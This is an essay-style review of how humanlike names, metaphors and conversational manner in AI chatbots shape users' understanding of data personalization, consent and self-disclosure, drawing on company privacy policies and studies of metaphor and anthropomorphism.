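# Humanlike framing of AI and informed consent to personalization

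## What users agree to when an AI system is personalized

Personalization means adapting a system's outputs, recommendations or advertising to one user, using data about that user. It is now common in consumer chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations in a new one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to choose the posts and advertisements a person sees. Users permit these uses, at least formally, when they accept terms of service, leave a default setting unchanged or press a button in a pop-up window. Companies also give many of these products human names and describe what they do with verbs such as "listen" and "remember". Users who accept personalization may therefore base their understanding of it more on the product's name and manner than on the company's privacy policy.

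### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her doctor has just diagnosed her with type 2 diabetes and asks what to cook this week. The message's data flow is the path it takes, including who receives it, for what purpose and how long they keep it. This path has up to seven stages: logging, retention, the memory feature, the inferred profile, human review, model training and advertising. Outsiders know about these stages mostly from the companies' own documents, which are only indirect evidence of what the companies do.

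Users cannot decline logging, because a company must receive a message to answer it. Under its *US privacy policy* (version of September 10, 2026), OpenAI collects the text of the prompt and any uploaded files, along with the user's IP address, the time, the device and browser, and a general location. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also collects Gemini's replies and data from any apps the user has connected. A diagnosis in a prompt therefore reaches the company together with the user's account, location and the time.

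Data retention varies by provider, and users control part of it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the periods below for its chatbot, Claude.

| Company | Ordinary rule | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Data it needs for legal, security or fraud reasons; text it has already de-identified for training |
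| Google | 18 months by default, adjustable to 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours if the user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | De-identified chats of users who allow training, for up to 5 years; chats flagged as breaking its rules, for up to 2 years |

When a user regrets a message and deletes it, the message is usually, but not always, gone from the company's systems a month later.

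The memory feature, which users can switch off, stores or retrieves information from past conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. A user who mentioned diabetes in March may therefore get low-sugar recipes in June without asking for them. Deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

A profile can contain things that the user never asked anyone to record. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that compiles a running summary of the user from many conversations. A year of questions about meals, tiredness and insurance could produce a description that no single message contained. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a system that infers a low income from the region where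 someone lives. OpenAI lets users read and correct the summary, but warns that it may omit details that the feature can draw on. The company says in its policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. However, a diagnosis that the user typed in does not have to be inferred, and OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

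Human review means that employees or contractors may read a user's messages. OpenAI gives four reasons for such access: investigating abuse or security incidents, providing support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of model training stops access only for the last reason. Google disconnects a subset of chats from users' accounts and sends them to reviewers. Turning off Keep Activity ends review to improve Google's services, unless the user sends feedback, but does not end review for safety. Disconnecting a chat from an account does not change its text. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that contract workers who read transcripts for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they obtained.

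Companies usually train their models on users' chats unless the user opts out. King and colleagues compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to do so. It had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records its change to a rule that lets it train on chats unless the user opts out. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but individuals have to opt out, and their opt-out covers only new conversations. Training is also the hardest stage to reverse. If a Claude user withdraws permission, Anthropic leaves her chats out of future training but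 does not remove them from models it has already trained.

Providers differ most on advertising. Anthropic runs no ads in Claude. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and that it will tell users if this changes. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation helps determine which ad appears, and past chats and memories can too if ad personalization is on. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but never see the chats, and OpenAI places no ads next to conversations about personal health. These promises cover where ads appear and what advertisers receive, but as worded, they leave unclear whether a stored memory of a user's diagnosis could help select an ad in a later chat about recipes.

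Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use conversations with its AI features to personalize content and ads. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using the AI, though the change did not at first apply in the EU or the UK. Meta promises not to use conversations about health to show people ads, but the promise does not mention recommended posts, videos and groups, which the same announcement covers. Under that wording, Meta could use the chat in the example to recommend a diabetes group to the user, but not to show her an ad for a glucose monitor.

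### Humanlike framing

Humanlike (or anthropomorphic) framing is the use of names, metaphors, appearance or conversational style to present a system as having human traits or doing what a person does. These forms are worth distinguishing because a company can change one without changing the others, for instance by renaming a function but keeping the chatbot's voice. An experimenter can do the same to find out which forms affect users.

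Names and metaphors explain a function by comparing it to something people do. "Memory" is the most common. "Dreaming", OpenAI's name for the background process that composes the user's summary, is more ambitious. In the same announcement, OpenAI compares its older system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Such language appears not only in marketing but also on the settings screens where users make their choices and in the notices that are supposed to inform them. In its privacy notice for Gemini, Google calls the product "your personal AI assistant" and lists what users "say to" it among the data that Google collects. A user who reads the notice to check her impression of the product will therefore find the same metaphors there.

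Conversational behavior is how the system writes or speaks. Berrick and Gray mention first-person pronouns, laughter at a user's jokes, and an "uhm" that signals uncertainty. Some chatbots are designed to go further and express sadness when a user has not confided in them for a while.

Interface design covers what the user sees and hears besides the words. OpenAI has offered nine voices for ChatGPT, each with a short character description such as "easygoing and versatile". Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated appearance with facial expressions for voice chats. In 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters with their own backstories in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so users' chats with the company's software appeared in the same list as their chats with friends.

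Berrick and Gray distinguish a system's *personality*, its human-like traits and behavior, from its *personalization*, the features that adapt it to an individual's preferences, behavior, history or context. Either can exist without the other. For example, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4, a model it released in 2025, never to open a reply by praising the user's question. That instruction shapes how the model behaves toward every user and requires no data about any of them. A news feed that shows more hiking posts to someone who has chatted about hiking is personalized but has no personality.

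Personalization and personality also tend to fall under different laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems*, a later article in the same series, links personalization mainly to privacy and data protection law, and personality mainly to product liability, consumer protection and tort, the law of civil wrongs. A diagnosis may count as sensitive data under US state privacy laws, which can require a company to get the user's consent before processing it (opt-in consent).

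Most chatbots have both personalization and a humanlike personality, and each can strengthen the other. Berrick and Gray argue that stored details can give users the mistaken impression that a system understands and cares for them. They also argue that a humanlike manner can make users less concerned about privacy and lead them to reveal more, which gives the company more data to personalize with. They present this as an analysis of risks and did not test it. Humanlike framing is also somewhat broader than personality. For example, the word "memory" on a settings switch is a humanlike name for a way of handling data, and users see it when they decide whether to allow that handling.

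### Assent and informed consent

Assent is the outward act of agreeing, such as clicking "Accept", whether or not the person understands what they are agreeing to. Informed consent requires notice, an understanding of the facts that matter to the decision, and voluntary permission for a specific use.

Notice is what a company tells users about its data practices. US privacy regulation relies heavily on notice, expecting companies to publish their policies and consumers to read them and decide. King and colleagues summarize extensive research showing that people rarely read these policies and often misread them when they do. In their own study, they had to analyze 28 documents, including six for OpenAI, to establish how six companies handle chat data. Some important practices appeared only in secondary pages, not in the main policy.

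No document can guarantee that a user understands what she is agreeing to. Understanding does not require technical knowledge. The user with diabetes needs a roughly correct idea of who may read her message, what else the company will do with it and whether she can take it back, but she does not need to know how a language model works. Her idea of how the system works, accurate or not, is called her mental model.

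Consent to personalization can be more or less voluntary. A Meta AI user who objects to personalized ads can stop using the chatbot. A ChatGPT user on the Free plan has more options because she can refuse ads in exchange for lower usage limits or pay for a plan without them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a deadline of October 8, 2025, after which existing users had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. They could continue with either setting, although someone eager to close the window may give the choice little thought.

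Specific authorization means that permission for one use does not carry over to another. OpenAI has separate controls for memory, model training and ad personalization, which is closer to this standard than a single "Accept" button. The controls still interact. If the training setting is on, OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models, so a user who turns on memory to get better recipes also adds to the material available for training.

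Companies do not always claim to have users' consent. For users in the EU and the UK, Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature, voice recognition and the use of audio recordings to improve its services. But it relies on "legitimate interests" to use chats to improve its models. This legal ground allows a company to process data without asking first, provided that the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. These users can turn off this use of their chats, but Google does not treat leaving it on as consent, and it should not be counted as consent.

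A company can produce the record of a user's click years later as proof of assent, but it has no comparable record of what she believed when she clicked. Humanlike framing is a problem for consent because it can lead her to misunderstand how her data flows even when every word of the notice is true.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, 2026, covers an optional function that connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records. OpenAI states there that it does not use data synced from those records to train its foundation models or target ads, but that it may use conversations that refer to the data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. These statements are consistent, and OpenAI discloses both. But because the rules depend on how OpenAI receives the information, a diagnosis synced from a hospital's records falls under one rule, and the user's question about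 that diagnosis falls under another. If she thinks of ChatGPT as one assistant who has learned one fact about her, she has little reason to expect this difference, since a discreet human assistant would treat both alike.

Humanlike terms for AI can be accurate. "Memory" correctly tells people that information persists from one conversation to the next, which is useful to know, and a more technical label might tell most of them less. But the word also leads users to assume, from their experience of people, that what they tell a chatbot stays with one listener. When a friend remembers a diagnosis, no contractor reads that memory and no advertising system uses it. Users expect the same of the chatbot even though the company never says so. US law already recognizes that a company can mislead people without saying anything false, since the Federal Trade Commission's test for deception covers omissions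 as well as statements.

How much such a mistake matters depends on what the user would have done without it. A user who would have accepted the same terms with full knowledge has lost little, but one who would have used a temporary chat, or saved the question for her doctor, has agreed to a data flow she did not know existed.

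## How names and metaphors change what people think a system does

People who mistakenly believe that a chatbot keeps secrets, as a friend would, are relying on a kind of reasoning that works well almost everywhere else.

### From a role to its duties

If a company calls its chatbot an assistant, a user who cannot see how the software works will guess what it does from what she knows about assistants, who work for somebody, take instructions and look after that person's affairs. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an administrative assistant, whom people expect to know their calendar but not the best recipe for stoat sandwiches. They expect the same skills and limits from an AI system described that way.

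A human assistant has duties as well as skills, such as being loyal to their employer and keeping what they hear in the office private. The job title doesn't state these duties, and users may assume without noticing that software called an "assistant" has them too.

The word "assistant" gives her a roughly correct idea of what the chatbot can do. It takes instructions, and it can use her calendar if she has connected it. But the word also leads her to expect loyalty and discretion, as from a human assistant who does not pass on what he knows, so she has a wrong idea of who will know about her diabetes. The company that runs the chatbot has her message as soon as she sends it.

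Calling a system a friend suggests that it will keep confidences. The name "copilot" suggests shared interests more than secrecy, because a copilot is on the same plane as the pilot.

Users also assign roles to a system themselves. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people thought of a voice assistant as a butler or secretary when they gave it commands, as a librarian when they looked something up and as a companion when they chatted. The company's name for the product is therefore only one influence on what users expect, and their expectations about confidentiality may change during a conversation.

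### The names now in use

Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features over four months from September 2024. The features came from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. Some have human names, such as "Aria" in the Opera browser and "Leo" in the Brave browser. More of the names come from working life: "Copilot" (Microsoft), "Companion" (Microsoft and Zoom), "Analyst" (Google Chat), "Cocreator" (Microsoft Paint) and "Assistant" (Proton Mail, Brave and Webex). The layout can reinforce what the name suggests. Snapchat lists its AI assistant among the user's conversations with friends, always at the top, and the user cannot remove it.

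Beignon and colleagues argue that the polite, "discreet" manner of these assistants reassures users that their personal data is safe. If so, users infer from the assistant's role that it has a duty to protect their data. But Beignon and colleagues based the claim on their own reading of interfaces and did not ask users what they believed. They collected examples from software that they and their acquaintances used and from open calls on social media, so the collection shows which names exist but not how common each one is.

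The other recurring metaphor in the collection is magic. Companies mark AI features with a spark icon and purple gradients, and the French search engine Qwant offers a "flash" answer that appears long after the ordinary results. Unlike a job title, magic doesn't imply any duties. As Beignon and colleagues point out, nobody knows how a magical thing should behave, so users have little basis for noticing that it is slow or asking what it consumes. By the same logic, they have little reason to ask where their text goes.

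Companies often mix these metaphors with plainer ones. For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (2025), Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor examined 12 commercial AI writing products in May 2024. They found tool-like elements such as sliders and menus in ten, magic-like elements in nine and a personified agent in seven.

### What people compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the public's own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month, except in four months when they had technical problems, and their samples matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ..." in their own words. The researchers discarded answers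 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors.

Researchers used software to group people's metaphors for AI by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). About 2% of the answers compared AI to a friend and 0.5% to a thief.

The researchers also scored each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They measured human-likeness by having a language model estimate how probable "he" or "she" would be in the sentence compared with "it". "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike. They measured warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to words that earlier research had linked to high or low levels of each.

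Participants whose metaphors suggested warmth and competence trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. The warmth and competence scores mattered about as much for trust as the number of AI tools a person knew or used. Human-likeness was also associated with trust, but less strongly. People who called AI a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Those who called it an assistant, friend, teacher or library also trusted it more, apparently because these metaphors suggest warmth and competence. Demographics, AI use and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

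The metaphors also changed quickly. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

These correlations cannot show that a metaphor produces trust. Someone may call AI a friend because they already trust it, and participants answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their later answers about trust. The survey also cannot show that product names caused the shift toward assistants and friends, although companies released many such products during those months.

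### Experiments that change only the description

To test whether a metaphor has an effect, researchers have to keep the system the same and change only the description. Khadpe and colleagues did this with a chatbot two years before ChatGPT appeared, and later studies of AI metaphors build on their work. In their main experiment, 140 people planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. Trained customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read. Four groups read that the bot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant" (warm and competent), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold), a "toddler" (warm but not competent) or an "inexperienced teenager" (neither). A fifth group read no description.

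Before the conversation, people given a metaphor that suggested a competent bot expected it to be easier to use than people given one that suggested an incompetent bot (3.10 against 2.41 on a five-point scale). Afterwards, the people given the incompetent metaphor rated the bot as more usable (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what they expected, so they are impressed when a "toddler" finds flights and disappointed when a "professional" lacks an answer.

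Describing the bot as warm had no such drawback. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot, wrote more (101 words versus 82) and stayed about four minutes longer. In a separate study, 80 people only read a description, and they were most interested in trying the bot described as warm and competent. A name like "assistant" therefore suits a company that wants new users, even if those users end up somewhat disappointed.

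The participants could correct their expectations because they saw the results. A user can learn within minutes whether a chatbot can find a hotel, but using it does not reveal who else reads the conversation. A mistaken belief about privacy could therefore last through years of use. This experiment did not test that, since its conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes and were about flights and hotels.

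Later experiments changed people's beliefs about a system's motives and its mind. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 310 people who used a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They first told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group believed what they were told, compared with 79% of the second and 44% of the third. The group that expected care also rated the chatbot's advice more highly. People thus accepted a favorable description of the chatbot's motives much more readily than an unfavorable one, and a company has an incentive to give the favorable one. However, the researchers described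 the motives explicitly, whereas a product name only hints at them.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much such models have each of 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47 for everyone else), and of emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62). It did not change ratings of bodily capacities.

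The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. Viewers had therefore inferred things about language models that were not in the video. This is the best evidence in these studies that when a system is presented in a role, people assume it has more features of that role than they were told about. The result held in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later.

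The companion video did not increase trust in the models' answers, which was highest among viewers of the tool video (4.77, against 4.31 for the companion video). *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) also found little effect on trust. The researchers wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each of 16 fictional products, then showed 954 people pairs of products, with one described in each way. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one with the humanlike description 51% of the time, which chance could explain. For personal assistants and recommender systems, however, the figure was about 56%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both kinds of product usually depend on data about the user, though the researchers did not choose them for that reason. Some participants also wrote that they distrusted both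 products and chose the one they considered less bad.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) likewise attributes trust in AI more to whether the system seems coherent and reliable than to warmth. The experiments show that descriptions change what people expect of a system and what kind of mind they think it has, but not that humanlike descriptions generally increase trust.

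This is weaker evidence against a privacy problem than it seems, because "trust" in most of these studies means confidence that the system works or that its answers are right. People confide in friends whose facts they would check, so a companion metaphor could make a user more willing to tell the chatbot a secret even if it left her trust in its answers unchanged or lowered it.

### Beliefs about where the data goes

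Researchers have seldom measured the beliefs that matter most for consent. The main outcomes in the experiments above are usability, adoption, mental capacities and several kinds of trust, not what participants believed about who would receive their messages, for what purpose or for how long. The same gap exists in research on interfaces. Carrera and colleagues gave 18 writers one of three writing systems with identical functions but an agent-like, tool-like or magical design. They then interviewed the writers about control and authorship, but not about the use of their drafts as data.

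In *Metaphors as Scaffolds*, Kim and Hiniker (2026) reanalyzed interviews in which 23 people aged 15 to 24 imagined a social space at Hogwarts, the school in *Harry Potter*, with the house-elf Dobby as a personal assistant. Dobby is known for his loyalty, and participants came to trust him within minutes. One gave him access to everything because house-elves are "super loyal". When the interviewer then mentioned a "House Elf Association", which stood for an institution that collects data, the same participant immediately began to make exceptions, starting with private material from when they were younger.

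The only change in that exchange was that the participant learned of an organization behind Dobby. The participant had assumed Dobby was loyal, granted him access for that reason, and withdrew some of it on learning who else was involved. This closely matches the inference from role to duty. However, the evidence is thin. Dobby is imaginary, the researchers had not designed the interviews to study metaphor, and a character known for loyalty is an extreme case. "Assistant" on a settings screen may suggest much less loyalty. Kim and Hiniker call for experiments that present identical privacy arrangements under different metaphors and track what people disclose.

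*Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners of smart home devices stated what they expected of their devices, then saw a simulated report on the devices' data practices and rated how well it matched. A similar experiment could give two groups the same chatbot under different names and ask each group who can read the conversation. If the answers did not differ, there would be much less reason to worry about names like "assistant".

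### Metaphors that teach accurately

Companies can reply that they have no literal vocabulary to use instead. Kim and Hiniker observe that even common privacy terms such as "walls" and "controls" are metaphors. Mechanical descriptions also affect people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video, and in the follow-up, viewers of that video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

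Metaphors can also teach people things that are true. Desai and colleagues credit the desktop metaphor, with its files, folders and trash can, with making computers familiar and helping them spread. Kim and Hiniker found a similar benefit for privacy in interviews with 25 young users of Discord, a chat service divided into servers and channels with different permissions. Without prompting, participants described it as a café, a town square or a house with separate sections. They used these comparisons to decide where to speak and to whom, and showed little of the frustration that young people often express about privacy settings.

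The reply answers a general objection to metaphors, but it does not defend every belief that a particular metaphor produces. Comparing Discord to a house works because a channel, like a room, admits some people and keeps others out. A user who relies on the comparison will usually be right about which other users can see her message, but it gives her no reason to think about the company that runs the servers. The name "assistant" likewise helps a user predict some of what a system does, but gives her no reason to think about the company that runs it.

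## Whether humanlike conversation makes people reveal more

A chatbot's manner has many more chances than its name to affect what a user tells it, because she reads the name in a second but may talk with the chatbot for hours. Researchers call revealing personal information self-disclosure, and they have two rival explanations for why people do so much of it with chatbots. One is that a chatbot seems like a person, answering warmly and asking how things went, so people treat it as they would a good listener. The other is that people confide in it because it does not seem like a person and, as software, cannot think less of them or gossip about them.

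These explanations lead to opposite predictions about design. If people confide in what seems human, a company that gives its chatbot a face and a warm tone should collect more personal information. If they confide because nobody is there to judge them, the same changes should make them more guarded. The explanations also suggest different misunderstandings about who sees the data. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a friend may expect it to keep her secrets, while one who thinks of it as a machine may assume that no human will read what she writes.

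### The early experiments

The idea that people treat computers as social partners is older than modern chatbots. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that whether consumers revealed intimate information to a computer depended on the sequence of the exchange and on reciprocity. People revealed more after the computer had offered information about itself, as they do with other people, even though the computer had no private life to reveal. Similarly, in a 2020 experiment by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues, people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings.

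Ischen and colleagues (2020) found in *Privacy concerns in chatbot interactions* that people disclosed more to a humanlike chatbot than to a machine-like one. The researchers attributed this to lower privacy concerns among those who saw the chatbot as more human. However, people disclosed no more to the humanlike chatbot than to an ordinary website, so the difference between the chatbots may have arisen because the machine-like one put people off.

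The best-known evidence for the opposite explanation is a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues. Participants answered health-screening questions from an animated human figure. The researchers led some of them to believe that software controlled the figure and others that a person did. Those who believed software was in control were less afraid to disclose, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed their sadness more openly. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

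*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on conversational user interfaces, collects further results of this kind. In one experiment, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated or human interviewer. In another, they were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". If that holds generally, "assistant" is not the best name for a product whose maker wants users to disclose more. Cox also describes the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. People who held this belief more strongly were more likely to disclose personal information to a chatbot.

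The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Moon and Lee changed how the system behaved, while Lucas changed whether people believed a human was operating it. Lucas's participants all saw a humanlike figure, and they revealed the most when they thought no human was operating it. A friendly chatbot with a clear "AI" label also combines a humanlike manner with a signal that no human is operating it.

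Both processes can also occur in the same conversation. The literature review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues with a survey chatbot. People reported disclosing more to a humanized version than to a plain one, but their answers also showed more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

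### Recent experiments on design

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of humanlike design. The researchers first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not human. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and roughly a quarter each mentioned whether it understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. In the experiment that followed, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

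The researchers varied two sets of features separately, which gave four versions of the chatbot. The first set was "design characteristics". The humanlike chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like one had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, uniform style. The second set was "conversational sociability". A highly sociable chatbot showed empathy and warmth, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while a less sociable one kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

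On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one. Either set of features alone produced about half that difference. People also wrote more to the most humanlike version, although the effect was small. The chatbot wrote more too, without being instructed to, and the researchers suggest that each side's longer messages encouraged the other to write more.

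Participants did not trust the chatbot more when it was more humanlike. In a game with real stakes, they could entrust up to 100 points to it, and they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect across the six countries combined.

Results differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more engaged and more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend, and people said they trusted it more. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but little sociability made people less inclined to use the AI again or see it as a friend, and they said they trusted it less. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Still, the differences are a reason for caution about experiments that recruited only Americans, as many of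 those on AI metaphors did.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, separated the features further. They had 1,256 people, nearly all American, ask a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot came in eight versions, combining a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and a friendly or procedural writing style. The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness the most, from 3.71 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. The photo had a smaller effect that was only borderline significant, and the name had no effect (3.86 against 3.85).

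This result weakens the case against human first names, but it is less informative about names such as "assistant" or "companion". "David" does not describe a role, so users cannot infer particular duties from it. The name may also matter more before a conversation than after one, when people can judge the chatbot by its writing.

None of the eight versions directly changed participants' trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. Yet participants who perceived it as more humanlike trusted it more, especially its goodwill. Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust through this perception. But they controlled only which design each participant saw, so the link between perception and trust is a correlation. People who tend to see software as humanlike may also tend to trust it.

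Both experiments are good causal evidence about engagement and trust, but neither measured self-disclosure. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately chose harmless subjects, such as food, and the conversations lasted a few minutes. Longer messages give users more room for personal details, but writing more about food reveals little.

### Experiments that measured disclosure

Where researchers have measured disclosure, the effects have been small or uncertain. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes an experiment with a robot that responded to people as an attentive listener would. Participants noticed this behavior and rated the robot as a better listener for it, but the main statistical test found no significant difference in how much information, thought or feeling they disclosed. A second analysis found that disclosure of information and feelings rose slightly as the robot's listening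 behavior increased, though both trends only just reached statistical significance.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed people for longer in *Tailored to you* (2026). They analyzed data from 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that started afresh every day, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a survey they had filled in beforehand. The experiment tested one humanlike feature, the ability to continue from the previous day's conversation. It did not compare a humanlike manner with a mechanical one, because all three chatbots conversed fluently.

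People who used the chatbot with memory did not report disclosing more to it or feeling closer to it than people who used the one without memory. The researchers also counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages. These counts rose daily in every group, but faster with memory, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16. On average, the memory group disclosed 3.34 pieces and the group without memory 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had not committed in advance to using these counts as an outcome, so another experiment needs to confirm them. If they hold up, people reveal slightly more to a chatbot that remembers them without noticing it, and studies that rely only on self-reports would miss the difference.

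Repeated use had clearer effects than memory. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and reported more intimate conversations. Afterwards they also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. Because the experiment had no group without a chatbot, it cannot establish how much of this change the conversations caused. But the results suggest that familiarity may produce many of the effects that critics attribute to special design features.

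### Does it help that a machine cannot judge?

A recent experiment contradicts the idea that people open up to machines because machines cannot judge them. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor writing by computer, or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. Participants were most willing to disclose to the doctor in the room (4.78), less willing with the doctor online (4.23), and least willing with the chatbot (3.85). They felt no freer from judgment with the chatbot.

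The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance. Many people in the online doctor's group also apparently did not believe the doctor was human, since they tended to agree afterwards that they had chatted with a machine (5.12 out of 7, against 5.92 in the chatbot's group). All the participants were imagining what they would do, and people may be franker with a real chatbot than they expect to be. Still, the result shows that a machine label does not reliably make people open up. When the subject is a possible symptom of psychosis, they may care more about whether the listener can help and is responsible for what happens next.

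Survey evidence from Japan, however, suggests that people may confide in AI because it is not human. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, analyzed 2,400 people's answers about their use of generative AI. One possible reason for using it was that they need not worry what the AI thinks, because it is not human. Among people who neither gave this reason nor said that the AI's thinking resembled their own, 8.9% had consulted it about something they could not tell others. This compares with 40.7% of those who gave the reason but did not report the resemblance, and 52.5% of those who did both.

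These differences are large, but the survey cannot show what caused them. People with a secret to discuss have a particular reason to value a listener that will not judge them, so they may have wanted to confide before they came to appreciate the machine. The two groups were also small (91 and 61 people). Of the 289 respondents who had confided something they could not tell others, about three quarters had not chosen freedom from judgment as a reason. It probably matters a great deal to some users, but it does not explain most of the confiding in this sample.

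### What users say about their reasons

Interviews can show how people combine motives, but they cannot measure how common a motive is or establish its effect. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details of grief and trauma. Yet most said AI does not feel what they feel or care about them. They opened up because it seemed to understand their situation, acknowledged their feelings and gave useful advice.

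A third possible explanation is that users find a chatbot's understanding valuable without mistaking it for a person, much as a reader can feel understood by a novel. If so, a reminder that "this is an AI" may do little to reduce disclosure, since these users already know.

Participants also gave the two original explanations, which sometimes directly conflicted. One participant felt less embarrassed because ChatGPT "is a computer program". Another valued the "human" element and would have been less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed robotic. Some participants felt manipulated and became less willing to share when a chatbot responded to complaints about its errors with sympathy instead of a correction.

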